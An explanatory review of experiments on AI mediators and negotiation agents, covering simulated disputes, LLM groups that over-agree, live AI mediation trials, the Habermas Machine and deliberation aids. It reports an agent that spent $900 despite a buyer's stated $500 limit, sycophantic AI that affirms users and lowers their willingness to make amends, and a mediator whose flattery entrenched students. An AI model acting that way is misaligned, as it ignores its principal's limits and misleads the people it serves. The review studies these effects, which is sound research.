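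Agents don't always use what they know about their own side. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a buyer who hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent bought one for $900. The buyer had stated the limit, so the agent didn't need to infer it. The same article reports that buyers with weaker agents tended to pay around 2% more than buyers whose agents were as capable as the seller's. Even if both agents understand their users perfectly, the user with the less capable agent may do worse.

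### Simulated civil disputes

None of these agents had a mediator. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, AAAI-26) simulated mediation in 330 civil disputes from a database of China's Supreme People's Court. The database omits the mediation conversations for privacy. Language models played the mediator and the parties. The parties stated their claims, heard a proposal and bargained over it for up to five rounds. A mediation counted as successful only if every party accepted the final solution.

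In more than 14,000 simulations, the researchers varied the parties' strategies, the causes of the disputes and the mediator's access to legal sources. Strategy had a very large effect.

| Strategy assigned | Success if one party follows it | Success if all parties follow it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 82% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
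| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

Chen and colleagues point out that these patterns agree with social theory. For example, when all parties were accommodating, 97% of mediations succeeded, but satisfaction averaged 53 out of 100, compared with 61 when all were collaborating. Theorists call this combination of agreement and dissatisfaction surface-level consensus. Disputes also settled less often when the researchers rewrote them to emphasise someone's misconduct (36%) than when the rewrite emphasised an outside cause such as a natural disaster (68%).

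The agreement with theory is weaker support than it seems, because an agent told to put its own interests first and dominate others will settle less often anyway, and the model's training data probably included the theories. No mediator in the study had to infer a party's strategy or values, so the study didn't test whether doing so would help. The results do show that a test's designer can move a mediator's success rate from 99% to 11% by changing the parties' instructions.

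To check the simulations' realism, legal experts wrote their own reconstructions of 20 of the disputes, and experts compared these with the simulations on 18 points. They rated most pairs as equally good. In half the cases, they thought the simulated parties communicated more effectively than those in the reconstructions. People in the middle of a real dispute may well be less articulate than either version. The comparison concerned how the participants behaved, so it does not show whether anything like 82% of these disputes would settle among people.

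A language model also judged the outcomes. On a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, its agreement with the experts was 0.67 for the risk of litigation but only 0.36 for the parties' satisfaction. The experts' agreement with each other about satisfaction was similarly low, at 0.34. Satisfaction is important for judging whether a conflict is over, but it was the hardest outcome to assess from a transcript.

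### Simulated groups that agree too often

In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) tested whether simulated groups reach agreement as often as real ones by replaying 100 human group discussions of a logic puzzle. Participants see cards such as A, K, 4 and 7, and decide which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right answer is A and 7. Shao created an agent for each participant, gave it the answer that person had chosen before the discussion, and had the agents hold their own discussion. Shao ran the model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in chat and reasoning modes.

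About a fifth of the people never posted a message. If their initial answers are counted as final, all members ended with the same answer in 24% of the groups. If only people who posted are counted, the figure is 57%. The fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which everyone posted. The people in these groups reached full agreement 51.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for their chat-mode replicas and 95.6% for their reasoning-mode replicas. The gaps are 34.1 and 44.4 percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals of 19 to 49 and 30 to 59.

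Shao chose this comparison after seeing the data. The preregistered test used all 100 groups and found gaps of 62 and 72 points, but silent participants account for much of that difference. Another comparison, based on the answers people submitted in 98 groups, found gaps of 34.0 and 43.9 points, so the smaller estimates don't depend on one way of counting.

When Shao replaced the puzzle's letters and numbers with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Skill at the puzzle therefore doesn't explain why the agents agreed so often. The rule that stopped the simulation as soon as agents agreed doesn't explain it either, since 87% of chat-mode groups and 100% of reasoning-mode groups agreed without it. Groups run on a different model, Qwen3-14B, also agreed more often than people, though the gap was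 smaller.

The agents seem to have reached agreement differently in the two modes. When Shao hid the agents' messages from one another, agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so discussion produced most of it. In reasoning mode, agreement fell only from 100% to 91%, and all of the remaining agreement was on the right answer. Those agents had probably dropped their assigned beliefs and solved the familiar puzzle separately.

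Instructing agents to stay in their roles reduced chat-mode agreement from 98.7% to 81.7%. Reminding them of their starting belief at every turn did not reduce it further.

### Testing a mediator on simulated parties

Excess agreement can make a useless mediator look excellent and hide the benefit of a good one. The reasoning-mode groups agreed about 96% of the time without a mediator, so the same rate with one would not show that it helped. A mediator could raise their agreement rate by at most 4 points, compared with 49 among the people. The simulation could also hardly show whether a mediator was good at drawing out quiet members, because only 0.2% of the agents stayed silent.

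A tester can't fix this by subtracting 34 points from every simulated result, because agents can differ from people in other ways on other tasks. When Shao replayed a classroom discussion about the ethics of using AI in hiring, which has no correct answer, the agents held on to their assigned opinions more stubbornly than the students had. With only five groups and 20 people, this is only a hint, but disputes about values are more like that discussion than a logic puzzle. Simulated parties might therefore make such disputes look harder to settle than they are.

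Comparing simulations with and without a mediator would separate the mediator's effect from the agents' own tendency to agree, but it wouldn't show that the effect was the same size among people. Shao recommends matching how much people and agents participate, distinguishing correct from incorrect agreement where a right answer exists, and repeating the test on different kinds of tasks.

Simulated parties are better suited to testing whether a mediator infers values accurately, because the tester knows the weights each party started with. This works only if the parties stick to those weights. In Shao's main runs, only 35% of agents in chat mode and 17% in reasoning mode finished with the answer they had been given. People also change their minds in discussions, but an agent that abandons its assigned priorities may report being satisfied with a deal that those priorities would rule out. Scoring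 the deal against the original weights avoids relying on the agent's own report.

Simulations can also expose faults that matter even if the simulated parties are unrealistic. If a simulated Ana can trick a mediator into revealing the least that Ben would accept, the mediator has a security problem, whether or not the real Ana would try it.

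## Experiments on disputes between two parties

People tend to start a negotiation with a mistaken idea of what the other side wants. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators expect the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, call this the fixed-pie error, because the negotiator treats the dispute as a pie of fixed size, where a larger slice for one person leaves less for the other.

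If Ana makes this error about Ben, she assumes that he also puts 60 points on quiet and only 10 on guests. She would think that a deal giving her quiet and him guests was worth 25 points to him, when it was actually worth 75. She would expect him to refuse, so she would probably never suggest it. The flatmates would split everything evenly and never learn that they had missed out on a combined 50 points.

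Thompson and Hastie also found that a substantial number of negotiators didn't notice when both sides wanted the same thing. Suppose Ana and Ben would both rather clean on Sundays, but each assumes the other prefers Saturdays. They may agree to alternate, which suits neither. This mistake appeared to be unrelated to the fixed-pie error, so a mediator that corrects one may not correct the other.

Negotiators learn as they talk, mostly within the first few minutes. Those who judged the other side's interests accurately did better, and those who learned early earned more than those who learned late. Thompson and Hastie report in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* that people who missed or underestimated the potential for joint gain were less successful.

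These findings are the main reason to expect value inference to help, but they are correlations. A good listener may understand the other side better and also bargain better, and a friendly opponent may both reveal more and concede more. Testing whether knowledge of the other side itself improves the outcome requires giving it to some negotiators, or to their mediators, and withholding it from others.

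A mediator might also help by proposing the trade. Thompson and Loewenstein describe how people value a concession less when it comes from their opponent. If Ben offers to give up quiet evenings, Ana may reason that he can't care much about them. She would be right, but that doesn't make the offer worth less to her. She might take it more seriously if the mediator made it.

Researchers built mediation software long before today's chatbots. *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010) presented a program that asked both negotiators for their preferences, followed the talks and proposed solutions. Lin, Gev and Kraus, in *Bridging the Gap*, brought an animated mediator into face-to-face negotiations. Language models can also follow arguments and insults expressed in ordinary language.

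### Mediation as observers see it

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues first tested whether a language model could tell when a dispute needed help. They used 1,782 role-played disputes between people over the basketball jersey. GPT-4 read each dispute one exchange at a time and rated how serious the situation was on a scale from 1 to 10. Disputes that ended in impasse averaged 5.51, compared with 3.16 for those that ended in agreement. Some of this gap comes from late in the conversation, when a walk-out is easier to predict and harder to prevent. Scores were also higher where the participants later reported more frustration with each other.

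The researchers then showed 106 crowd workers a dispute up to the point where a mediator stepped in, along with one intervention by the model and one by an untrained person. The workers didn't know which was which. 71 of them thought the model's intervention would be more effective, and the other 35 chose the person's. However, the people in the disputes never read these messages. An observer may like a balanced, well-phrased suggestion that would anger someone who believes he has been cheated.

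In a second study, untrained human mediators took part in 98 live disputes between a buyer and a seller. When the mediator said something, 81% of disputes ended in agreement, compared with 77% when the mediator stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison may slightly understate how much the mediators helped, since they probably stepped in more often when things were going badly. The mediators also rated their own performance higher than the buyers and sellers did.

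Afterwards, the researchers had a newer model, GPT-4o, mark where it would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the human mediator's timing was closer to the model's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half. The parties were also more satisfied when the timing was similar. Hale and colleagues take this as evidence that people mediate better when they act more like the model.

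Calm disputes could explain the link between similar timing and better outcomes. The measure of timing adds up the running differences between the two mediators' interventions, so a dispute in which neither would intervene counts as a perfect match, and most such disputes would have ended well anyway. Impasses were also less common when the human and the model intervened for the same kind of reason, a measure that excludes disputes in which the human stayed silent. This is still a correlation, and it may only show that some disputes are easier both to understand and to settle.

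### An AI mediator in live disputes

Hale and Gratch provide a better test, because they assigned live disputes to different mediators. In their experiment, 164 people played the seller, and GPT-4o always played the buyer. Some disputes had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human, and some had none. The AI mediator used a small model to monitor the conversation and determine when to intervene, and a larger one, GPT-5, to write the messages.

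Once the two sides had exchanged eight messages in total, either could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers could earn a bonus of up to $3 by getting a deal that met their stated priorities, but they lost it if anyone walked away. Human mediators could also earn a bonus, which grew with the share of the possible joint gain that the parties achieved.

Both kinds of mediator could see both sides' weights, so neither had to infer anything.

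| Mediator | Disputes | Walk-aways | Impasse rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 26 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 32 | 54.2% |
| Untrained human | 50 | 29 | 58.0% |

The AI condition had the fewest impasses, but the differences between conditions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.53). The experiment was too small to provide much evidence either way. A rough 95% confidence interval for the AI's effect, compared with no mediator, runs from 25 percentage points fewer impasses to 11 points more. Reliably detecting a true difference of 7 points would take about 800 disputes in each condition.

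The AI buyer also makes the results hard to apply to disputes between people. In the original collection of jersey disputes, where people played both sides, about one in five ended in impasse. In this experiment, more than half did when there was no mediator. Hale and Gratch used an AI buyer to create situations that needed mediation, and they seem to have succeeded. But both parties had to agree to a deal, so any mediator had to persuade a language model as well as a person.

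The effect on emotion was clearer. The sellers' average score for negative emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages to 0.18 just after them. It didn't fall significantly after messages from human mediators.

People often calm down after an outburst whatever anyone says to them. To allow for this, Hale and Gratch had the small model mark where it would have intervened in the disputes that had no mediator. Sellers didn't become significantly less negative after those points, so the AI's messages probably had a calming effect. Positive emotion also rose after the AI's messages, from 0.09 to 0.14, but the difference between the conditions was not significant (p = 0.11). Nearly half of the disputes in the AI condition still ended with someone walking away.

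### Did the mediator find better trades?

Hale and Gratch expected a good mediator to make the most difference where the parties had the most to trade. They measured this with integrative potential. To calculate it, multiply the parties' weights on each issue, add up the results, divide by the lengths of the two lists, and subtract the answer from 1. The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. With Ana's weights of 60, 10 and 30 and Ben's of 10, 60 and 30, this gives

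1 − (60 × 10 + 10 × 60 + 30 × 30) / (√4,600 × √4,600) = 1 − 2,100 / 4,600 ≈ 0.54.

The number is only a rough guide to what a trade could add. If Ana put all 100 points on quiet and Ben put 50 on quiet and 50 on guests, the best trade would again yield 50 points more than an even split, but the formula would give only 0.29.

As integrative potential rose, the parties' joint points rose more with the AI mediator than with the human one, though the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.056). The evidence was a little stronger for the seller's points alone (p = 0.04) and weaker for the buyer's (p = 0.16).

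Even if the effect is real, it's not clear that it comes from better trades. With the average seller's weights, the best trade would add about 18 points to the roughly 100 that an ordinary agreement is worth to the two parties together. A walk-away scores zero for both sides, so joint points in this experiment depend far more on whether the parties reached a deal than on how good the deal was. Hale and Gratch don't report joint points for agreements alone.

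The buyer also had the same priorities in every dispute, with most of the points on the refund. High integrative potential therefore mostly meant that the seller didn't mind giving a refund. The AI may have been better at getting these sellers to a deal that was already within reach. The analysis left out the disputes without a mediator, so it can't show whether the AI helped or the untrained human mediators made things worse.

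The AI might have helped by suggesting trade-offs, which it did at 38% of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7% for human mediators. In one message, it proposed a full refund if the buyer paid for return shipping, with both sides posting neutral updates to their reviews. A human mediator told the parties only in general terms that both would have to make some compromises.

The AI may have come up with such packages from the weights or from the conversation, where both sides kept repeating their demands. We can't tell which, because every mediator had the weights.

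### A mediator that has to find out

Bergen and Kraus studied the inference that Hale and Gratch's mediators did not have to make. Their AI mediator had four parts, each using GPT-4o. The first talked to the student about chores, quiet hours and guests. The second rated the student from 1 to 5 on eleven scales, including how much each issue mattered, how frustrated the student sounded and how much they trusted the mediator. The third approved or rejected each message before the student saw it, and the fourth wrote a one-page report for a human mediator to use later.

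The AI's error in predicting disputants' priorities was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the professional mediators. This is the best evidence so far that a machine can learn a disputant's priorities from a short conversation. Its predictions also became more accurate as the conversation went on.

However, it's hard to know how good an error of 0.61 is. Suppose the students' ratings typically differed from the average by 0.9 points, which wouldn't be unusual on a five-point scale. A program that gave every student the average ratings would then have an error of 0.9 without using anything the students said. In that case, the AI would have learned something about individual students' values, while the professionals would have learned almost nothing. If the ratings varied less, the AI's advantage over that program would shrink. Bergen and Kraus report no such baseline, and they don't specify whether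 the error covers only the three issues or all eleven scales.

The averages in the table may also leave out some students. Bergen and Kraus list 20 students in the AI condition and 18 in the human one, but averages such as 3.47 and 3.09 can't come from 20 and 18 whole-number ratings. All the averages would fit groups of 15 and 11.

Accurate inference didn't make the students more flexible. The disputed issues came to matter slightly more to those who had talked to the AI. Bergen and Kraus call this entrenchment, but they report no significance test for the difference between the two groups.

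People can still trade concessions when the issues become more important to them. If Ana comes to care a little more about quiet, guests and chores alike, quiet still matters most to her, so she can still concede on guests. But she may also want to win on all three.

In a second study, Bergen and Kraus tried to reduce the flattery that they thought was responsible. They told the AI to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how likely the student's plan was to work. They also set stricter rules for the component that vetted messages, which then intervened on 22.2% of messages, up from 2.6%. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell from 36.6% to 16.8%, slightly below the professionals' 18.9%.

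The students became more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. The changes therefore stopped the flattery. We don't know whether they also kept the students from becoming more entrenched, because Bergen and Kraus don't report whether the issues still became more important to them.

### What affirmation does to a conflict

Larger experiments give some reason to think that flattery does cause the problem. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to an AI that either endorsed their side of a conflict or did not.

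In one experiment, 804 people read about a dispute in which online commenters had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They then read an AI's response and answered as if they were the narrator. Those who read a response that affirmed the narrator rated themselves about 2 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about 1.5 points less willing to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

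In the other experiment, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own past. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People who had talked to the affirming AI felt about 1 point more in the right and were about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. In the version published in *Science* in 2026, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people and again find that a single conversation can reduce people's willingness to make amends.

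The affirming AI mentioned the other person less often and was less likely to consider their point of view, which may explain its effects, though that part of the analysis was exploratory. Participants rated its answers as better and trusted it more. A company that trained a mediator on its users' ratings might therefore end up with one that people liked but that made their disputes worse.

Both 2025 experiments compared one AI with another, without a group that talked to no AI. Some of the gap may therefore come from the non-affirming AI making people more willing to apologise, and we can't separate this from the affirming AI making them less willing. The experiments also measured only what people said they would do, and the other person in the conflict didn't take part. Still, they show that an assistant can make a settlement less likely without getting anyone's values wrong. For example,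 an assistant that has correctly inferred how much Ana cares about quiet could very persuasively tell her that Ben is being selfish.

### Values that people refuse to trade

The mediators described so far look for something each side would accept in exchange for a concession. Some people regard such offers as an insult. Psychologists call a value sacred when a person treats it as a moral commitment that no benefit could justify giving up, whether or not it is religious.

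Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, all of whom opposed the compromises they were asked about. Some were absolutists, who said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify the compromise. Absolutists made up 46% of the settlers on giving up land, 54% of the students on Jerusalem and the refugees' right of return, and more than 80% of the refugees on the right of return.

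Each participant then reacted to one version of a hypothetical peace deal, chosen at random. In one experiment, settlers saw these versions.

| Version | Terms |
|---|---|
| Basic | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and absorbs no refugees, and there are two states |
| With a payment | The same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years |
| With a symbolic concession | The same, and the Palestinians give up any claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them |

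Adding the extra benefit made non-absolutists who opposed the compromise less angry and less inclined to support violent opposition, but it made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Absolutists also reacted badly in other versions, where the added benefit was a life free of war and violence, so their reaction wasn't only because the money looked like a bribe.

The symbolic concession reduced absolutists' anger, cutting the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust by about half. It also reduced support for violence among settlers and refugees, though the evidence for settlers was weaker. In the settlers' deal, the concession changed little in practice, since Israel was not going to absorb any refugees anyway. Ginges and colleagues also found that such concessions didn't make people more confident that a deal would succeed. Absolutists seem to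 have cared that the other side was giving up something sacred too.

The researchers heard much the same in interviews, where a speaker from each side wanted a verbal acknowledgement from the other before discussing terms. A Hamas spokesman told them in 2006 that if Israel apologised for the Palestinians' tragedy of 1948, negotiations over the right of return could follow. A former Israeli general said that Israel could deal with Hamas once it felt that Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state.

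It is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere. The deals were hypothetical, and it's easier to reject a billion dollars in a survey than in a real negotiation. Earlier laboratory experiments, mostly with American students, found that people were fairly willing to modify commitments they called sacred. *What Sustains Wars*, a later work on devoted fighters, repeats the warning that material incentives could backfire, but also accepts that ordinary calculation plays a large part in many struggles for power and resources.

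If even some disputes involve sacred values, those values are a problem for any system that represents values as weights. Suppose a third flatmate keeps the kitchen free of pork for religious reasons, and Ben wants to cook bacon. If she turns down €20 a month, such a system will infer that a pork-free kitchen is worth more than that to her, and it may suggest that Ben offer €50. Each offer would make her angrier, but the system would treat her refusals as information about her price. She might respond much better if Ben apologised for having once used her pan.

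A mediator could try to avoid this by asking, as the researchers did, whether any benefit would be great enough. But if people learn that the mediator stops asking for concessions on anything they call sacred, they will have a reason to call more things sacred. Ana, for example, may then claim that her preference for quiet evenings is a moral commitment.

### The experiment still missing

Bergen and Kraus measured how accurately a mediator inferred people's priorities, without having them negotiate afterwards. Hale and Gratch did run negotiations, but they told every mediator the participants' priorities. No published experiment seems to have varied what the same mediator knows about people's priorities to see how that affects their negotiation.

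Pairs of people would try to resolve a dispute with the help of the same AI mediator. Each pair would be randomly assigned to one of three conditions: the mediator would receive the weights that both sides had reported, weights that it had inferred from a private talk with each, or no weights. Everyone would have the private talk, so that being heard didn't affect only one group. If mediators with reported weights did better than those with none, that would show that knowing people's values helps. The gap between the results with reported and inferred weights would show how much errors in inference made mediation worse.

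A mediator given no weights could still learn a lot from the argument itself. A fourth group, in which the mediator unknowingly received a different pair's weights, would show whether it used the weights at all. If these disputes went as well as the others, the mediator's calm tone and steady supply of proposals would explain its success.

The true weights each party places on the issues are harder to determine. Many negotiation experiments assign them by telling participants how many points each issue is worth, so the researcher knows them exactly. But participants are then pursuing values that aren't their own, and they are unlikely to hold any of them sacred. Hale and Gratch let participants choose their own weights, and many changed their ranking of the issues by the end. An experiment on real disputes would also have to deal with changing weights.

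The experiment would also have to be larger than previous ones. If about half the disputes ended in impasse without the weights, it would take roughly 170 disputes in each group to detect a fall of 15 percentage points in the impasse rate. With four groups and a person on each side of every dispute, that means nearly 1,400 participants.

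## Experiments on group discussion

Experiments on group discussion have varied the information an AI mediator has about people, though mostly to see whether a group endorses a statement rather than whether it settles a dispute. The best-known system is the Habermas Machine, built at Google DeepMind. It reads each group member's opinion on a political question and writes a statement that all of them should be able to accept. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

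*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator with 5,734 people in the UK. Most came from an online recruitment platform, but 200 formed a sample representative of the UK population.

### From opinions to a group statement

A group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. Each member has five minutes to write an opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The opinions average 65 words.

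A language model drafts many candidate statements from all the members' opinions. A second model, a personalised reward model, predicts how much each member would endorse each draft, based on what that member wrote. The system uses these predictions to rank the drafts for each member, then counts the rankings as ballots with the Schulze method. This voting rule picks the draft that beats every other in majority contests, and if the contests form a cycle, it compares the sizes of the majorities. Near-identical drafts can't split the vote under this rule, which helps because a language model may write the same thing several times in slightly different words.

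Suppose Ana, Ben and Clara want a rule about guests on weeknights, and the system predicts these rankings.

| Draft statement | Ana | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guests on weeknights | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |
| Guests on any night | 3rd | 1st | 3rd |
| Guests until ten on weeknights | 2nd | 2nd | 1st |

The third draft wins because it beats each of the others by two votes to one. None of the flatmates has seen the drafts or voted yet.

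The participants then read and rank several statements, and the same voting rule picks a winner from their real votes. Each participant writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, runs another simulated election, and asks the participants to rank the resulting statements. Finally, they choose between the initial winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

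The Habermas Machine therefore infers values only in a limited sense. It predicts which texts people will prefer but never produces a list of anyone's values. If Clara wants guests to leave at ten because she gets up early, the system can use that reason to predict which draft she will like, but it does not separately estimate how much she values sleep.

### The comparison with human mediators

To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but they received training in writing group statements and a generous bonus whenever the group preferred theirs. The other members saw one statement from the mediator and one from the AI, and preferred the AI's 56% of the time.

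The AI's statements were longer, averaging 126 words compared with 105, and length affected the ratings. Members still endorsed the AI's statements more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 readers found the AI's statements clearer, more informative and better at capturing the majority's view. The panel's ratings did not differ significantly on whether the statements included the minority's view or summarised the opinions fairly.

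The AI wrote somewhat better first drafts than motivated amateurs did. The comparison doesn't cover second drafts, because nobody wrote critiques of the human mediators' statements. In the groups that had a second round with the AI, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one between 64% and 68% of the time.

### Did the groups become less divided?

Before and after each session, participants rated how much they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The researchers measured agreement within a group by subtracting the smaller side's percentage from the larger side's. A group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60, and a unanimous group scores 100.

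The average score rose by about 8 points. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the score rises by 40, so the average change is equivalent to this happening in one discussion out of five. In the first of three cohorts, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Participants gave these ratings straight after the session, so we don't know how long the agreement lasted.

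To test whether division had fallen simply because people learned what others thought, the researchers had 372 people in 75 groups rate one another's opinions, with no group statement. Agreement in these groups didn't change. The difference between the mediated and unmediated groups was statistically significant, so the statements seem to have had an effect that reading opinions alone did not.

However, the people in the control groups didn't talk to each other either. The experiment therefore can't show that the Habermas Machine reduces division more than an ordinary conversation would, and it doesn't show that the AI reduces division more than a human mediator does. In an exploratory analysis, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the AI's. Singh's summary of the paper, that AI mediators left groups less divided than human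 mediators did, goes further than the evidence.

The 200 representative participants met online for three weekly sessions as a virtual citizens' assembly, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Agreement within their groups rose too, and on some questions opinion moved in the same direction across the assembly. For example, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. The asylum result is a change of opinion more than a fall in division, since about half still didn't support the policy.

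### What happened to minorities

A mediator can raise agreement by writing for the majority and ignoring everyone else. To check for this, Tessler and colleagues used a program that represents a text as a list of 768 numbers. For each question, they drew a line between the lists for "agree" and "disagree", then located every opinion and group statement along it. The positions of people's written opinions correlated with their own ratings at 0.64, so the method is informative but rough.

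In discussions that began with a disagreement, the minority made up 29% of the group on average. Its opinions had a proportionate weight of 0.29 in the initial statements. The weight rose to 0.36 after the critiques, probably because the first statement leaned towards the majority and so the minority had more to object to.

On average, the participants' own views moved the other way, towards the majority. The initial majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%. Clara might therefore get an extra sentence in the household's statement and still end up agreeing with Ana and Ben. The ratings don't show whether people in her position found the others' reasons convincing or got tired of disagreeing. But Tessler and colleagues found that groups that read more majority-leaning statements were no more likely to move towards the majority, which suggests that repetition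 alone didn't cause the shift.

### Does predicting preferences matter?

A language model might write a popular statement simply because it summarises well, without predicting anyone's ranking. Researchers can test this with an ablation, in which they remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the 2024 study's ablations, high endorsement was mostly due to the simulated election, meaning the predicted rankings together with the vote.

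This is the closest test so far of whether inferring people's preferences helps a group find a statement it can accept. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) gives some idea of the size of the effect, using an earlier version of the system. A language model drafted 16 statements and a reward model chose among them. Compared with single drafts from the same language model, the chosen statements raised the odds of stronger agreement by about 13% (95% confidence interval roughly 3% to 24%). Training the language model on statements that people had rated highly had a larger effect in that version, raising the odds by about 49% compared with giving it a few examples in a prompt.

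Even if choosing the best of 16 drafts clearly helped, that wouldn't prove that the system had captured particular people's preferences, because a reward model that had learned only what most people like, such as a balanced tone, could also pick a better draft. A stricter test would run the simulated election with a different group's opinions, much like the swapped weights suggested for two-party disputes.

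In a related test, Bakker and colleagues secretly left one or two members' opinions out of the process. The excluded members rated their agreement with the resulting statements 0.47 points lower than the others did on a seven-point scale. Both groups rated the statements' quality nearly the same, so poor writing doesn't explain the lower agreement. The omission seems to have affected both the drafting and the choice between drafts, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

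The 2024 study made a similar comparison using critiques. After 245 people had written theirs, they ranked statements from a version of the system that was given the critiques and from one that was not. The groups ranked the statements from the version with the critiques higher. Everyone had put the same effort into critiques, so this result also rules out that effort as the only reason people liked the revised statements.

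These experiments show that the mediator used what people told it, and that this made its statements more acceptable to them. However, they measured only endorsement. No published result seems to show how much of the fall in division came from the predicted rankings, so whether good inference reduces conflict remains untested here too.

### The choice of welfare function

Bakker and colleagues also tried several ways of combining the predicted scores. They used a family of welfare functions with a single setting, α (alpha), which controls how much the function favours people with low scores:

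W = ((u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n)^(1/(1−α))

Here u₁ to uₙ are the members' predicted agreement scores. When α is 0, W is their average, so the system follows the utilitarian rule. As α approaches 1, W approaches the nth root of the product of the scores, which ranks statements in the same order as the Nash product if the scores are treated as gains. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score, as in the egalitarian rule, which Bakker and colleagues call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls.

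In the flatmates' choice between agreements X, Y and Z, these three rules picked three different options. In the experiment, the choice of rule made no reliable difference to how much members agreed on average or to how much the least satisfied member agreed. One possible reason is that the wording of a draft can be adjusted more freely than the terms of a house agreement. Adding a concession to the dissenter may barely lower the others' agreement, so the same draft can do well under every rule. The reward model's predictions may also have been too rough for the differences between the rules to show.

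The later system replaced these functions with a vote. Tessler and colleagues (2026) explain that adding up scores raises the problem of whether one person's scores can be compared with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate.

### What has followed

The main results are two years old, and the Habermas Machine used Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. The Habermas Machine's specially trained reward model predicted people's rankings better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger general-purpose model that was prompted but not trained for the task. Newer general-purpose models may predict the rankings as well as the reward model did.

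Some researchers have since tried to reach more people. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a statement for each table, then repeating the process for clusters of ten tables and finally for all ten clusters together. Residents could inspect the statements at every level. But a concern that gets half a sentence in each table's statement could easily disappear by the third round, and the proposal still needs testing. Other researchers want to reduce the work for participants, who have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) describes AI representatives that deliberate on their users' behalf.

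### Helping people talk to each other

An AI system can also try to improve a discussion without predicting what the group will accept. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) built an assistant that suggests ways to rephrase messages during an online political argument. The user can accept a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. In a randomised trial, giving the assistant to one person led their partner to rate the conversation more highly. Both people also became more willing to let political opponents express and promote their views, although neither changed their position on the policy.

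Two people who still disagree about a policy may have much less of a conflict if each can bear to hear the other out. This experiment would look like a failure if we measured conflict only by how far apart people's positions were. For Ana and Ben, who have to keep sharing a kitchen, being able to hear each other out might matter more than a joint statement about guests.

Another approach is to prepare people before they meet. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, randomly assigned 1,173 people in the United States to three kinds of preparation, then put them in 391 groups of three to discuss a policy by text. The policies were work requirements for Medicaid, an end to federal funding for public broadcasting, and police use of live facial recognition.

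Some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked them to explain their view, separate what they knew from what they assumed, and imagine how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

Groups that had talked to the chatbot had better discussions than the video groups (by 0.31 standard deviations) and groups whose members had reflected alone (by 0.27). The first difference means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit appeared only in groups whose members disagreed at the start.

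Gemma 4 31B, the same language model that had run the chatbot, scored the quality of the discussions on a scale that covers things such as how well people justify their claims and how they treat counterarguments. If participants picked up the chatbot's phrasing, the model may have given them higher scores for it. Li and colleagues compared the scores with those of a second Google model and had people check a sample of 108 messages. They report good agreement, which reduces this concern, but it would be more convincing if people scored whole discussions without knowing how the groups had prepared.

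The chatbot didn't change how far people's opinions moved over the whole experiment. On a seven-point scale, the average shift was 0.73 with the chatbot, 0.76 after reflecting alone and 0.79 after the video. People who used the chatbot did more of their rethinking before the discussion.

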